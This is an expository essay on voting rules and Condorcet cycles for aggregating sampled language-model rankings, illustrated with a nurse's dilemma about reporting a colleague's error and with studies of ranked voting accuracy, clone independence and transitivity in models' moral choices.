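It isn't obvious that T should win. No sample ranks T last, while 35 rank R last, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. For the 40 samples that rank R first, T might be almost as good as R, or it might be a serious failure only slightly better than silence. The Borda count gives T one point from each of these samples in either case. Whether wide acceptability should count for this much depends on what the samples represent.

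Three voting rules can even pick three different winners from the same rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives 23 rankings of options A, B and C from which instant runoff picks A and the Borda count picks C. Plurality would pick B, which has the most first places.

### Gains on questions with right answers

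Wang, Wang and Huang tested the three ranked rules on six question-answering tasks. Three were multiple-choice and covered commonsense questions, school science and algebra word problems. The other three were completing factual statements, working out dates and unscrambling words, and for these the model had to come up with its own candidate answers and rank them. The researchers drew eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the ranked rules with a plurality vote over eight ordinary replies, each with a single answer. The table gives the plurality vote's average accuracy over the six tasks and the percentage points each ranked rule added.

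| Model | Plurality (%) | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.47 | +2.76 | +2.20 | +3.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | +4.63 | +4.59 | +4.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66 | +2.90 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.73 | +1.61 | +0.90 | +1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.04 | +3.21 | +2.68 | +3.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.03 | +1.95 | +1.87 | +2.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.45 | +2.10 | +1.86 | +1.95 |
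| Phi-3-7B | 71.35 | +1.49 | +0.86 | +1.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.36 | +4.94 | +4.85 | +5.33 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.93 | +0.48 | +0.16 | +0.37 |

Every average went up, but the strongest model gained least, and all ten models are now old. The choice among the three ranked rules mattered much less than the step from single answers to rankings, since the best and worst rules were only 0.2 to 1.1 points apart for any one model. The Borda count came last of the three for all ten models. Approving the top two options did worse still, changing the average by between −1.67 and +0.54 points on the four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. So the rules that gave second places the most weight helped least, perhaps because the lower places contain little information when only one answer is right.

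The gains also varied by task. With instant runoff, GPT-3.5 gained between 1 and 2 points on each multiple-choice task, but 11 on dates and 12 on unscrambling words. A moral question with a fixed list of options is more like the multiple-choice tasks, where the gains were smaller. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) also describes the gains from ranked voting as modest.

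### The rule or the prompt

The plurality vote and the ranked rules used different ballots. The worked examples that Wang, Wang and Huang used to get rankings discuss every option, and a model that follows them may simply reason more carefully about the alternatives. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the voting rule would require a plurality vote on the first choices of the ranked ballots, which the researchers do not report.

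Two of their experiments with Llama-3-8B partly address this. In one, they took the top option from a single ranked reply, without voting. This did not consistently improve on a single ordinary reply and did worse on the factual statements, so they attribute the gains to the voting. But a prompt can make the mistakes in single replies more varied without changing how often they occur. Any one wrong answer would then be less likely to get enough votes to win, which would make plurality voting more accurate too.

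The other experiment varied the number of ranked candidates from one to five. With one candidate there are no lower places, so all three ranked rules reduce to plurality. They still beat the ordinary plurality vote on the factual statements, probably because the prompt had changed. On the commonsense questions, the ranked rules needed two candidates to beat it.

In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) compared the rules more cleanly by applying all of them to the same ballots. They collected ten rankings per question from one model at a time, using eight models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, instant runoff's accuracy was within 0.6 points of plurality's. The Borda count was more accurate than plurality in six combinations, less accurate in 16 and equally accurate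 in two. Its largest advantage was 2.3 points, for Llama-3-8B on a benchmark with ten options per question.

Both studies tested GPT-3.5 on the school science questions. The ranked rules scored about 2 points higher than plurality when the prompts differed. When the rules counted the same ballots, the Borda count matched plurality and instant runoff scored 0.1 points lower. The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5's plurality accuracy was about 9 points higher in the first study, which suggests that the set-ups differed in other ways too. Still, on multiple-choice questions, asking for a ranking seems to raise accuracy more than the choice of counting rule does.

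Both studies graded the winner against an answer key, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The nurse's case has no answer key, so we can't use a point gained on algebra to judge whether T is a better verdict than R.

The lower places in a sampled ranking can be unreliable. Wang, Wang and Huang print eight replies to a question about whether a man's attitude at a funeral should have been straightforward, serious, solemn, somber or funny. Six of the eight rankings put "funny" above at least one other option. The reasoning for one of these described "funny" as inappropriate and insensitive, but the ranking put "serious" last, below "funny". Plurality would ignore a mistake like this, but the Borda count gives a swap at the bottom of a ranking as much weight as a swap at the top. Anyone who plans to use the Borda count on moral rankings should first check that the lower places match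 the reasoning.

### Who writes the list of options

A ranking also needs a list to rank, and somebody has to write it. Suppose the hospital's list includes a fourth option, reporting the error now by email (E), and every sample puts it directly below R. Nothing else changes:

- R, E, T, S: 40 samples
- S, T, R, E: 35 samples
- T, R, E, S: 25 samples

First place is now worth three points. R has 205, T has 185, and S and E have 105 each, so the Borda winner changes from T to R, even though 60 of the 100 samples still rank T above R. Each option has gained one point for every ranking that places it above E, which adds 100 points for R but only 60 for T.

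R overtakes T only if it ranks above E in more than 80 of the 100 rankings. If half of the samples put E just above R instead, R and E get 155 points each and T keeps its win. A model with no real preference between the two versions could still rank one above the other that often if it favours whichever version the prompt lists first.

Near-duplicates affect the other rules differently. If the 40 samples that favour reporting split evenly between R and E, plurality gives them 20 votes each and S wins with 35, so the nurse would say nothing because reporting was listed twice. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same effect in a group where 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

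Under reciprocal rank, adding a second version of T directly below the original pushes R down in 60 rankings. R's average falls from 0.642 to 0.571 while T's stays at 0.625, so T wins. Instant runoff picks R throughout, except that E can take R's place if more samples prefer the email version.

Nicolaus Tideman named independence of clones in 1987. Two options are clones if every ranking places them next to each other, and a rule is independent of clones if deleting one of them never changes the result, except that a deleted winner's clone may take its place. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) lists instant runoff among the few well-known rules with this property. Plurality and the Borda count lack it. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is much stricter because it covers every other option, not just clones.

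The definition of clones depends only on candidates' positions in the rankings. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that two extremists from opposite sides would be clones if all voters put both of them at the bottom. Wang, Wang and Huang illustrate the Borda count with a question that asks in what sealed thing Danny found an old film. Five of eight samples put "clingfilm" first and three put "cabinet", the correct answer. The Borda count picks "cabinet" by 35 points to 34 (last place earns one point in their version). But "cave" is next to "cabinet" in all eight rankings, so the two are clones. Without "cave", "clingfilm" wins by 29 to 27, so the correct answer won only because the question mentioned a cave.

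But options that mean the same thing may not be clones. Another printed question, about dancing, offers both "falling down" and "fall down". The three samples that ranked "falling down" first ranked "fall down" fourth out of five. Instant runoff's guarantee doesn't cover such a pair, and Delemazure proves that with four or more options, the guarantee can fail even when only a tiny share of the rankings separates the pair.

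If a hospital has a language model write the options, the list is likely to contain clones. Delemazure examined 2,581 cases in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their views. At least one pair of statements was an exact clone pair in 36.5% of cases, against 17.3% for random rankings, partly because many groups ranked the statements almost identically. Where only one of the five people had ranked another statement between the two in a pair, the result survived the deletion of either one for 85% of pairs under instant runoff, 73% under plurality and 71% under the Borda count.

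Moral options don't come in a fixed list as election candidates do, so whoever writes the list has to decide whether reporting in person and reporting by email are one option or two. Under the Borda count, that decision can change which option wins. A quick check is to delete each near-duplicate from the rankings already collected and count again. A better check is to ask the model again with the shorter list, since the model may rank the remaining options differently when the near-duplicate is absent.

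## Pairwise majorities and how cycles arise

Adding a second way to report the error changed the Borda winner in the nurse's case, but 60 of the 100 samples still ranked talking to the colleague first (T) above reporting now (R). Some voting rules use only pairwise counts like this one, which show how many samples prefer each of two options. An option that beats every other option in these counts is a *Condorcet winner*. T was one, because it also beat saying nothing (S) by 65 to 35. Plurality, instant runoff and mean reciprocal rank all picked R instead.

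The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts an option that only ties with some of its rivals. The difference rarely matters here, since a pair with an odd number of valid answers can't tie.

### Asking about every pair

An experimenter can take pairwise counts from full rankings or ask the model about one pair at a time. With $k$ options there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Asking about each of the nurse's three pairs 50 times in each presentation order takes 300 calls.

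Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this on a much larger scale. Each of their tasks had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. One task came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. The researchers showed seven open-weight models every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly. They labelled the two items with randomly chosen letters, so that a liking for the letter A could not systematically favour one item, and they discarded any reply that named neither letter. The remaining replies went into a matrix in which $a_{ij}$ is the number of runs that chose item $i$ over item $j$. The choice rate is then

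$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ij}+a_{ji}}.$$

Discarded replies can distort this rate if one order produces more of them. Suppose R wins 70% of 40 valid replies when it comes first and 40% of 100 valid replies when it comes second. Pooling the replies gives R 68 wins out of 140, or 49%, so T has the majority. Averaging the two rates, which gives both orders equal weight, puts R at 55%, so R has the majority. Chawla and colleagues also built a matrix from averaged rates as a check.

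Forcing a choice also hides indifference. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking randomly. If the prompt insists on an answer, a model with no preference between R and T will have a choice rate near 50%, and chance will decide which one gets the majority.

### A profile with no Condorcet winner

Suppose 100 samples rank the nurse's options like this:

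- R, then T, then S: 40 samples
- T, then S, then R: 35 samples
- S, then R, then T: 25 samples

Each row of the table shows how many samples prefer that option to each of the others.

| | over R | over T | over S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| T | 35 | – | 75 | 110 |
| S | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |

R (report) beats T (talk to the colleague) by 65 to 35, T beats S (say nothing) by 75 to 25, and S beats R by 60 to 40. These majorities form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each sample ranks the options consistently. Whichever option the hospital chooses, a majority of the samples rank another option higher.

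Condorcet published the paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a group split equally among the same three kinds of ranking, where every pairwise majority is two thirds. So a cycle can occur without close votes, and drawing more samples won't remove it if the model's underlying probabilities are split this way.

The row totals are the Borda scores, because an option earns one Borda point each time a sample ranks it above another option. The pairwise data is therefore enough to compute the Borda winner, which is T. It isn't enough for plurality or instant runoff, which depend on which option each sample ranked first. R has the most first places in the rankings, 40, so plurality picks R. Instant runoff eliminates S and then also picks R, by 65 to 35.

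### Rules that break a cycle

The *Copeland* rule scores each option by the number of rivals it beats. R, T and S each beat one, so all three tie. Wasson and colleagues used Copeland scores to rank moral principles from most to least serious, but only for sets of choices without a cycle, where the scores reproduce the majority order.

*Minimax* picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. R's worst defeat is 40 to 60, T's is 35 to 65 and S's is 25 to 75, so R wins.

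*Ranked pairs* starts with the largest majority and works down, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts T over S (75) and R over T (65), then rejects S over R (60), which gives the ranking R, T, S. The rule overrules the 60 samples that put silence above reporting, because theirs is the smallest of the three majorities.

Minimax and ranked pairs agree here but can differ with more options. Suppose R, T and S form a cycle in which each majority is about two to one. Suppose also that 49 of 100 samples rank a fourth option, calling an anonymous hotline, first, and the other 51 rank it last. The hotline loses to every other option, but only by 51 to 49. Minimax picks it because the other three options each have a worse defeat, while ranked pairs puts it last.

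A statistician might instead fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The fit finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. It puts every option on one scale, so its predicted majorities can't form a cycle, whatever the data. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so they rank the options in the same order as the Borda count. For the nurse, the fitted probabilities are about 52% for T against R and about 57% for R against S. Most samples favoured R over T and S over R, so the fit reverses two of the three majorities, whereas ranked pairs reversed one.

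Language-model developers often use a Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices between responses into a reward score for training. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward score can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry model still produces scores when the preferences contain a cycle, so an experimenter who looks only at the scores won't notice it.

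### Sampling error and presentation order

Sampling error can produce a cycle that isn't present in the model's underlying choice rates. Suppose a model chooses R over T 65% of the time, T over S 75% of the time and R over S 55% of the time. R is the Condorcet winner, but its lead over S is small. If the experimenter draws 21 samples for each pair, S gets a majority over R in about a third of experiments, and the three majorities form a cycle in about 30%. The cycle rate falls to about 8% with 201 samples per pair and to less than 0.1% with 1,001.

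Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading choice rates from token probabilities, but experiments that sample answers need a statistical test. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked Llama models to choose between gambles. They used ten random seeds and both presentation orders, which gave 20 answers per pair. They compared a model of choice that forbids cycles with one that allows any choice rates. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the cycle-free model, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

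The cycle-free model in that test is *weak stochastic transitivity*, which Wasson and colleagues call the weak utility model. It requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two rates. A language model can violate this stronger condition without producing a cycle. For example, if it chooses R over T 90% of the time, T over S 60% and R over S 70%, the last rate is below the required 90%, but R still wins a majority against both T and S.

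Chawla and colleagues test the strong condition. They generate 1,000 artificial data sets in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates, then check whether the real choices violate the condition by more than the artificial ones do. If they do, a single scale with random noise doesn't explain the real choices, but the test doesn't show how many cycles there are.

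Presentation order can also create a cycle. Suppose a model always picks the option shown first, and each pair is shown in only one order. If the prompts put R before T, T before S and S before R, the answers form a perfect cycle. If the prompts follow the order of the original list (R, T, S), the answers form a perfect ranking, which is just as meaningless. Showing each pair equally often in both orders brings all three rates to 50% and reveals that the model has no preference.

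However, averaging over the two orders can produce a cycle that neither order has. Wasson and colleagues give a numerical example of how averaging can do this, and its numbers fit the nurse's case:

| Presentation | R over T | T over S | R over S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 90% | 60% | 90% | R, T, S |
| The reverse order | 20% | 90% | 0% | T, S, R |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | cycle |

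The model gives a consistent ranking under each presentation order, but the two rankings disagree, and combining them produces the cycle in the bottom row. An experimenter should therefore look for cycles within each order before averaging across the orders.

### Cycles that a mixture of rankings can explain

The two presentations in the table work like two voters with different rankings. Rankings can also differ under a fixed prompt if a model answers from one consistent ranking in some runs and from another in others, which is called a *mixture of orderings*. In the cyclic profile, 40% of the samples follow one ranking, 35% another and 25% a third. If each run drew a ranking with these probabilities and the experimenter asked about only one pair per run, the choice rates would approach the same 65, 75 and 60% over many runs. The cycle would appear even though the model never held a cyclic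 preference.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this argument about people in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). A violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone has intransitive preferences, and they found that data from many of the studies designed to elicit intransitive choices were consistent with a mixture of ordinary rankings.

A mixture can't produce every cycle, though. Consider three claims that together go round the loop: R ranks above T, T above S, and S above R. No ranking makes all three true, because R would then have to be above itself. No ranking makes all three false either, since the reversed claims form a loop as well. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. Averaging over any mixture of rankings gives

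$$1 \le P_{RT} + P_{TS} + P_{SR} \le 2,$$

where $P_{RT}$ is the rate at which the model chooses R over T, and so on. For three options this is a complete test: if the sum lies between 1 and 2, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those rates.

The nurse's rates sum to $0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.0$, which is exactly the limit. This means every ranking in the mixture must make two of the claims true, and only the three rankings in the profile do. Only one of those, R, T, S, puts R above S, so its share must be 40%, the rate for R over S. The same reasoning gives 35% and 25% for the other two, so the pairwise rates are enough to reconstruct the profile. Usually they aren't enough. For example, if all three rates are 50%, the model might be using all six rankings equally, or only R, T, S and its reverse in equal shares.

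Now suppose each option beats the next at a rate of 0.8. The rates sum to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can reach because each ranking adds at most 2 to the average. A full cycle adds 3, so if every run came from a fixed set of three pairwise choices, at least 40% of those sets would have to be cycles. The sum could exceed 2 because each prompt mentions only two options, so different considerations may decide each pair. The model might choose R over T for the patient's safety, T over S out of honesty, and S over R because saying nothing protects the colleague from a disciplinary hearing. Or the model may use consistent rankings, but with probabilities that change with the pair in the prompt. The test rules out only a mixture that stays the same across all three prompts.

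Failing the test and having a cycle are separate matters, as two examples from Wasson and colleagues show:

| R over T | T over S | S over R | Cycle? | Sum | Possible mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | 1.8 | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | no | 2.5 | no |

In the second row, the model always chooses reporting over talking and talking over silence, but it splits evenly between reporting and silence. S has no majority over R, so there is no cycle, but these rates can't come from rankings. A model that always ranked R above T and T above S would also always rank R above S.

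Passing the test does not prove that a model has rankings. If half the runs followed the cycle R, T, S and half followed the opposite cycle, all the rates would be 0.5 and the sum would be 1.5, which passes. Averaging over conditions makes passing easier. Suppose all three rates are 0.8 in one presentation order and 0.2 in the other. The sums, 2.4 and 0.6, both fail, but the averaged rates sum to 1.5 and pass. Wasson and colleagues point out that averaging can make choices fit a mixture but never stop them from fitting one.

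Temperature also affects the result when the model answers with a single token. Changing the temperature never moves a choice rate across 50%, so it can't create or remove a cycle, but it changes the sum. At temperature 0.5, rates of 65, 75 and 60% become about 78, 90 and 69%, and their sum rises from 2.0 to 2.37, so the same model passes the test at one temperature and fails it at another. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested choices between gambles at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. An experimenter who uses a single temperature should report it with the result.

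Sampling error can also push the nurse's sum above the limit of 2. With 100 separate runs per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.08, so if the model's true sum is exactly 2, the measured sum would exceed it in roughly half of experiments. A sum calculated from 100 complete rankings can never exceed 2, because at most two of the claims can be true in any one ranking.

Applying the test to every set of three is enough for up to five options, as Song and colleagues note, but not for larger sets. Wasson and colleagues had seven moral principles, which can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so they used a linear program to check whether any weighted average of those rankings reproduced all 21 choice rates.

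### How often cycles appear by chance

A model with no preferences will still produce some cycles. If a fair coin decides each of the three comparisons, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction, so cycles appear 25% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues, 2013) used the same baseline to test whether female fish choosing among three males gave consistent orderings more often than the 75% expected by chance.

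Random rankings produce fewer cycles, because a ranking ties the three choices together. If a randomly chosen ranking puts R above T, the chance that it also puts R above S is two thirds instead of one half. R's two contests therefore tend to go the same way, and R has a better chance of winning both. With many samples, the chance that a given option beats both rivals is $\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13$, or about 30.4%, compared with 25% under coin flips. Three options share this chance equally, so

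$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) = 1 - 3\left(\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\right) \approx 8.8\%.$$

The chance of a cycle is even lower with only three samples, at 5.6%, because each sample must give a different one of the three rankings that form a loop.

The ballot format therefore changes how many cycles to expect from the same model. Suppose a model draws every answer from the six possible rankings of three options with equal probability. If the experimenter asks for full rankings, about 8.8% of large profiles will contain a cycle. If the experimenter asks about each pair in separate runs, answers about different pairs are independent, and 25% of large profiles will contain a cycle. Larger samples don't close this gap, because the true rate for every pair is exactly 50% and chance always decides the majority. If 15% of a set of three-option dilemmas produced cycles, that would be fewer than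 expected by chance for pairwise prompts but more than expected for full rankings.

These baselines rise quickly with the number of options. With four options, the six pairs have 64 possible outcomes, of which only 24 are rankings, so coin flips produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. Wasson and colleagues calculate that with seven options, only 0.24% of the roughly 2.1 million possible outcomes are rankings. Finding no cycles among seven options is therefore strong evidence that a model's choices have some order, but a single cycle is only weak evidence that they are disordered.

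### Cycles at the top and lower down

Not every cycle affects the verdict. Suppose the nurse could report the error, say nothing, alter the patient's chart or complain about the colleague on social media. Reporting might beat each of the others in pairwise votes while those three form a cycle. Reporting is still the Condorcet winner, and Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs all pick it. A hospital that only wants to know what the nurse should do can ignore the cycle, but the cycle matters to a researcher who wants a complete ranking or a score for each option, because neither can reproduce all the majorities.

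If a coin flip decides each pairwise majority among four options, there are 64 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 40 (62.5%) contain a cycle, but only 32 (50%) have no Condorcet winner, because in the other 8 a Condorcet winner beats all three options in the cycle. If the samples are instead uniformly random rankings of the four options, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is about 17.5% when there are many samples. With seven options, coin flips almost always produce a cycle, but about 11% of outcomes still have a Condorcet winner. An experiment that reports only the share of profiles with a cycle will therefore overstate how often the majorities fail to pick a verdict.

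Liu and colleagues analyse the two questions separately for people's rankings of possible responses, using uniformly random rankings and a family of uneven distributions. As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain with at least three voters, and the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero. That chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses with three voters, and almost as fast as one over the number of responses with many voters. A model ranking a long list of moral options will usually favour some of them far more strongly than these distributions allow, but the result is still a reason to keep the list short.

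The absence of a Condorcet winner also affects Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that the same paper studies. Two copies of a model compete to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is always to give it. Liu and colleagues prove that otherwise, the best strategy is to choose at random among several responses. For preferences like those in the nurse's cyclic profile, the model would recommend reporting the error 50% of the time, saying nothing 30% and talking to the colleague 20%. People would not prefer any other response or mixture of responses to this one more than half the time, but a hospital that followed the recommendations would stay silent about three in ten errors.

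## Whether sampled moral preferences form cycles

Language models' moral choices occasionally form Condorcet cycles. The most direct evidence comes from Wasson and colleagues, who had five models compare seven kinds of moral violation in pairs. About 2% of the triples in their results form a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Presentation order was a bigger problem, because swapping the two options in each prompt could almost reverse a ranking for three of the five models.

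### Sixty sets of moral choices

The seven principles are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They come from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. One-sentence stories describe violations of each principle. Wasson and colleagues used people's ratings from an earlier survey to group the stories into six blocks, from the most serious violations to the mildest. In the most serious block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

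The models picked the morally worse of two violations, so a Condorcet winner here is the violation judged worse than each of the others. Each model supplied 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one set for each combination of six blocks and two presentation orders. The researchers ran the queries between January and April 2026, and newer models have since superseded all five. The table gives the number of sets, out of 12, that passed each test. Its last column totals the cyclic triples that Wasson and colleagues list for each model, out of 420.

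| Model | No cycle | One ranking, every pair at 90% or more | Fits a mixture of orderings | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

A set failed weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles, if even one of its 35 triples formed a cycle. Fifteen of the 24 failing sets had exactly one. If the choices had been coin flips, the average set would have had nearly nine cycles, and only about one set in 400 would have had none. So the 40% failure rate overstates how disordered these choices were.

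Many of the majorities were weak, though. DeepSeek's choices were free of cycles in nine sets, but each of those sets had at least one pair in which it favoured the higher-ranked violation less than 90% of the time. The cycle test treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so a trivial change to the prompt might create or remove some of these cycles.

Most sets failed the mixture test, which checks whether the choices could come from several consistent rankings drawn at random. A model with a firm ranking can still fail it. Suppose a model picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 92%. Rankings with A above B and B above C must then make up at least 98% of the mixture, and all of them put A above C, so 92% is too low. This is how Llama 4 could meet the 90% standard in block 3 and still fail. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly and allowed only for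 rounding, so even a small shortfall counts as a failure. They conclude that there is little evidence that models draw on several rankings, but the pass rate doesn't measure how close the failing sets came to passing.

One cycle seems to come more from the stories than from the prompt. In block 2, a staff member talks over the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle among these three violations in both presentation orders, and Llama 4 had one in a single order. No other triple formed a cycle in both orders for more than one model.

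### When the two options swap places

Wasson and colleagues compared the two presentation orders for each model and block, for a total of 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, switching the order changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples. In eight, it changed whether the set had a cycle.

The figure of 26 does not distinguish a swap between two neighbours in the ranking from a complete reversal, but the published rankings do. In 14 of the 30 comparisons, both orders gave a cycle-free ranking. Nine of these were from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and in each, at most three of the 21 pairwise majorities differed between the two orders. The other five were from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, and in each, between 17 and 20 differed.

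If a majority flips when two stories swap places, the model chose the same number, 1 or 2, more often in both orders. Gemini did this for 20 of the 21 pairs in block 5, so position decided nearly all of its majorities there, even though its ranking in each order was perfectly consistent. Grok met the 90% standard in only one set, the reversed version of block 1, where it ranked the loyalty violation worst and the liberty violation least bad. In the original order, it ranked these two the other way round.

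A cycle-free set is therefore poor evidence that a model ranks moral violations, unless the ranking stays the same after the swap. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek did much better by that standard than the five models did overall.

Swapping the presentation order also changed which violation ranked worst in 8 of the 14 comparisons with two clean rankings. In blocks 4 and 5, Gemini ranked the physical-care violation worst in one order and least bad in the other. Each order had a clear Condorcet winner, but an experimenter who used only one order would have reported a winner that the other order put last.

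### What averaging adds and removes

Researchers often pool a model's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern. To see what pooling would hide, Wasson and colleagues also averaged the model's 12 choice probabilities for each pair of principles, from six blocks and two orders, and ran the same tests on the averages.

Four of the five models now passed both the cycle test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. The averages make these models appear to share a consistent moral hierarchy, but Gemini's choices had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 sets, and for three of the models the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets behind it. According to the paper's tables, those three are Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The paper's text names GPT-5.2 as one of them, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is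 the same as its ranking in block 4.

Wasson and colleagues call this an *aggregation artifact*, meaning structure that averaging created. Gemini's nearly opposite choices average to rates close to 50%, which a mixture of rankings can easily fit.

Averaging the two orders can cancel a position bias, so a ranking that appears only after averaging could still be the best available estimate of how the content affects the model. Averaging over blocks is harder to defend because each block contains different stories. It produces a ranking of principles that may not describe the model's choices among any seven actual violations.

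The paper's averages combine blocks and orders, so they don't show how much each contributed. Averaging just the two orders within each block would separate their effects, and Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities needed to do this.

The models may also agree because some stories describe worse acts than others. Averaged over the six blocks, people rated the physical-care (3.15 on a five-point scale) and sanctity (3.13) violations as the most wrong, and the authority (2.5) and loyalty (2.1) violations as the least. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini have the same top two and the same bottom two, in the same order. A model that responded only to how bad each act was, without any view about principles, would produce much the same hierarchy. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity may influence the rankings.

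Averaging can also create cycles, as the numerical example of two different rankings showed. This happened with Llama 4, whose averaged choices have at least 11 cyclic triples, although no single set of its choices had more than five. Six of those 11 triples are not cyclic in any of its 12 sets. Eleven is close to the maximum of 14 for seven options, and more than coin flips would usually produce.

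### Whether the cycles remove the winner

Wasson and colleagues don't report how often a Condorcet winner was missing, but readers can partly work this out from their lists of cyclic triples. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, so it can't belong to a cyclic triple, in which each option loses to one of the other two. If every option appears in at least one cyclic triple, there is therefore no Condorcet winner.

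Llama 4's averaged choices meet this condition. The list includes these four triples:

- authority, emotional care and fairness
- authority, sanctity and physical care
- authority, liberty and fairness
- emotional care, loyalty and sanctity

The 11 listed cycles together include all seven principles, so each principle loses to at least one other and beats at least one. This is inferred from the published list, which seems to be one triple short. The listed cycles determine the directions of 19 of the 21 pairwise majorities relative to one another, and whichever way the other two go, at least one more triple must form a cycle. An extra cycle would still leave no principle that beats all the others.

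The same test does not show that any of the 60 separate sets lacks a Condorcet winner. Thirty-six sets have no cycle, so they have a winner unless there are exact ties. In each of the other 24, the listed triples leave out at least one principle, which might beat all the others. So between 36 and 60 sets have a winner.

It is probably closer to 60, at least for the models that position affects least. Physical care appears in only 2 of the 39 cyclic triples, and it came first or second in 28 of the 36 cycle-free rankings. Emotional care, which usually ranked lower, appears in 25 of the triples. In GPT-5.2's two failing sets, the cycle is among authority, emotional care and loyalty, which the model ranked in the last three places in both orders of blocks 3 and 4. A cycle among the lowest-ranked violations doesn't affect which violation is the worst. The guess is much less reliable for Llama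 4, Gemini and Grok, because reversing the presentation order often moved physical care to the bottom, where it would also be absent from the cycles.

Pooling gave four models a cycle-free ranking but left Llama 4 without a Condorcet winner, although at least four of its 12 sets had one. An experimenter who varies the prompt to cancel out its biases should check the pooled result for a Condorcet winner, since winners in the separate sets don't guarantee one.

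### Cycles in other kinds of choice

Studies of non-moral choices also find that cycles are rare, and they help explain when cycles appear. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge which of two replies better followed an instruction. For each of about 800 instructions, they took replies from three systems and checked whether each judge's preferences among them were consistent. The headline rates of inconsistency were 4 to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

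Those rates include ties. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5 and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted a triple as inconsistent if a judge preferred A to B but rated both equal to C. Without ties, the rates were below 3% for both judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate came mostly from ties, because it favoured one answer position so strongly that averaging over the two orders gave probabilities near 50%.

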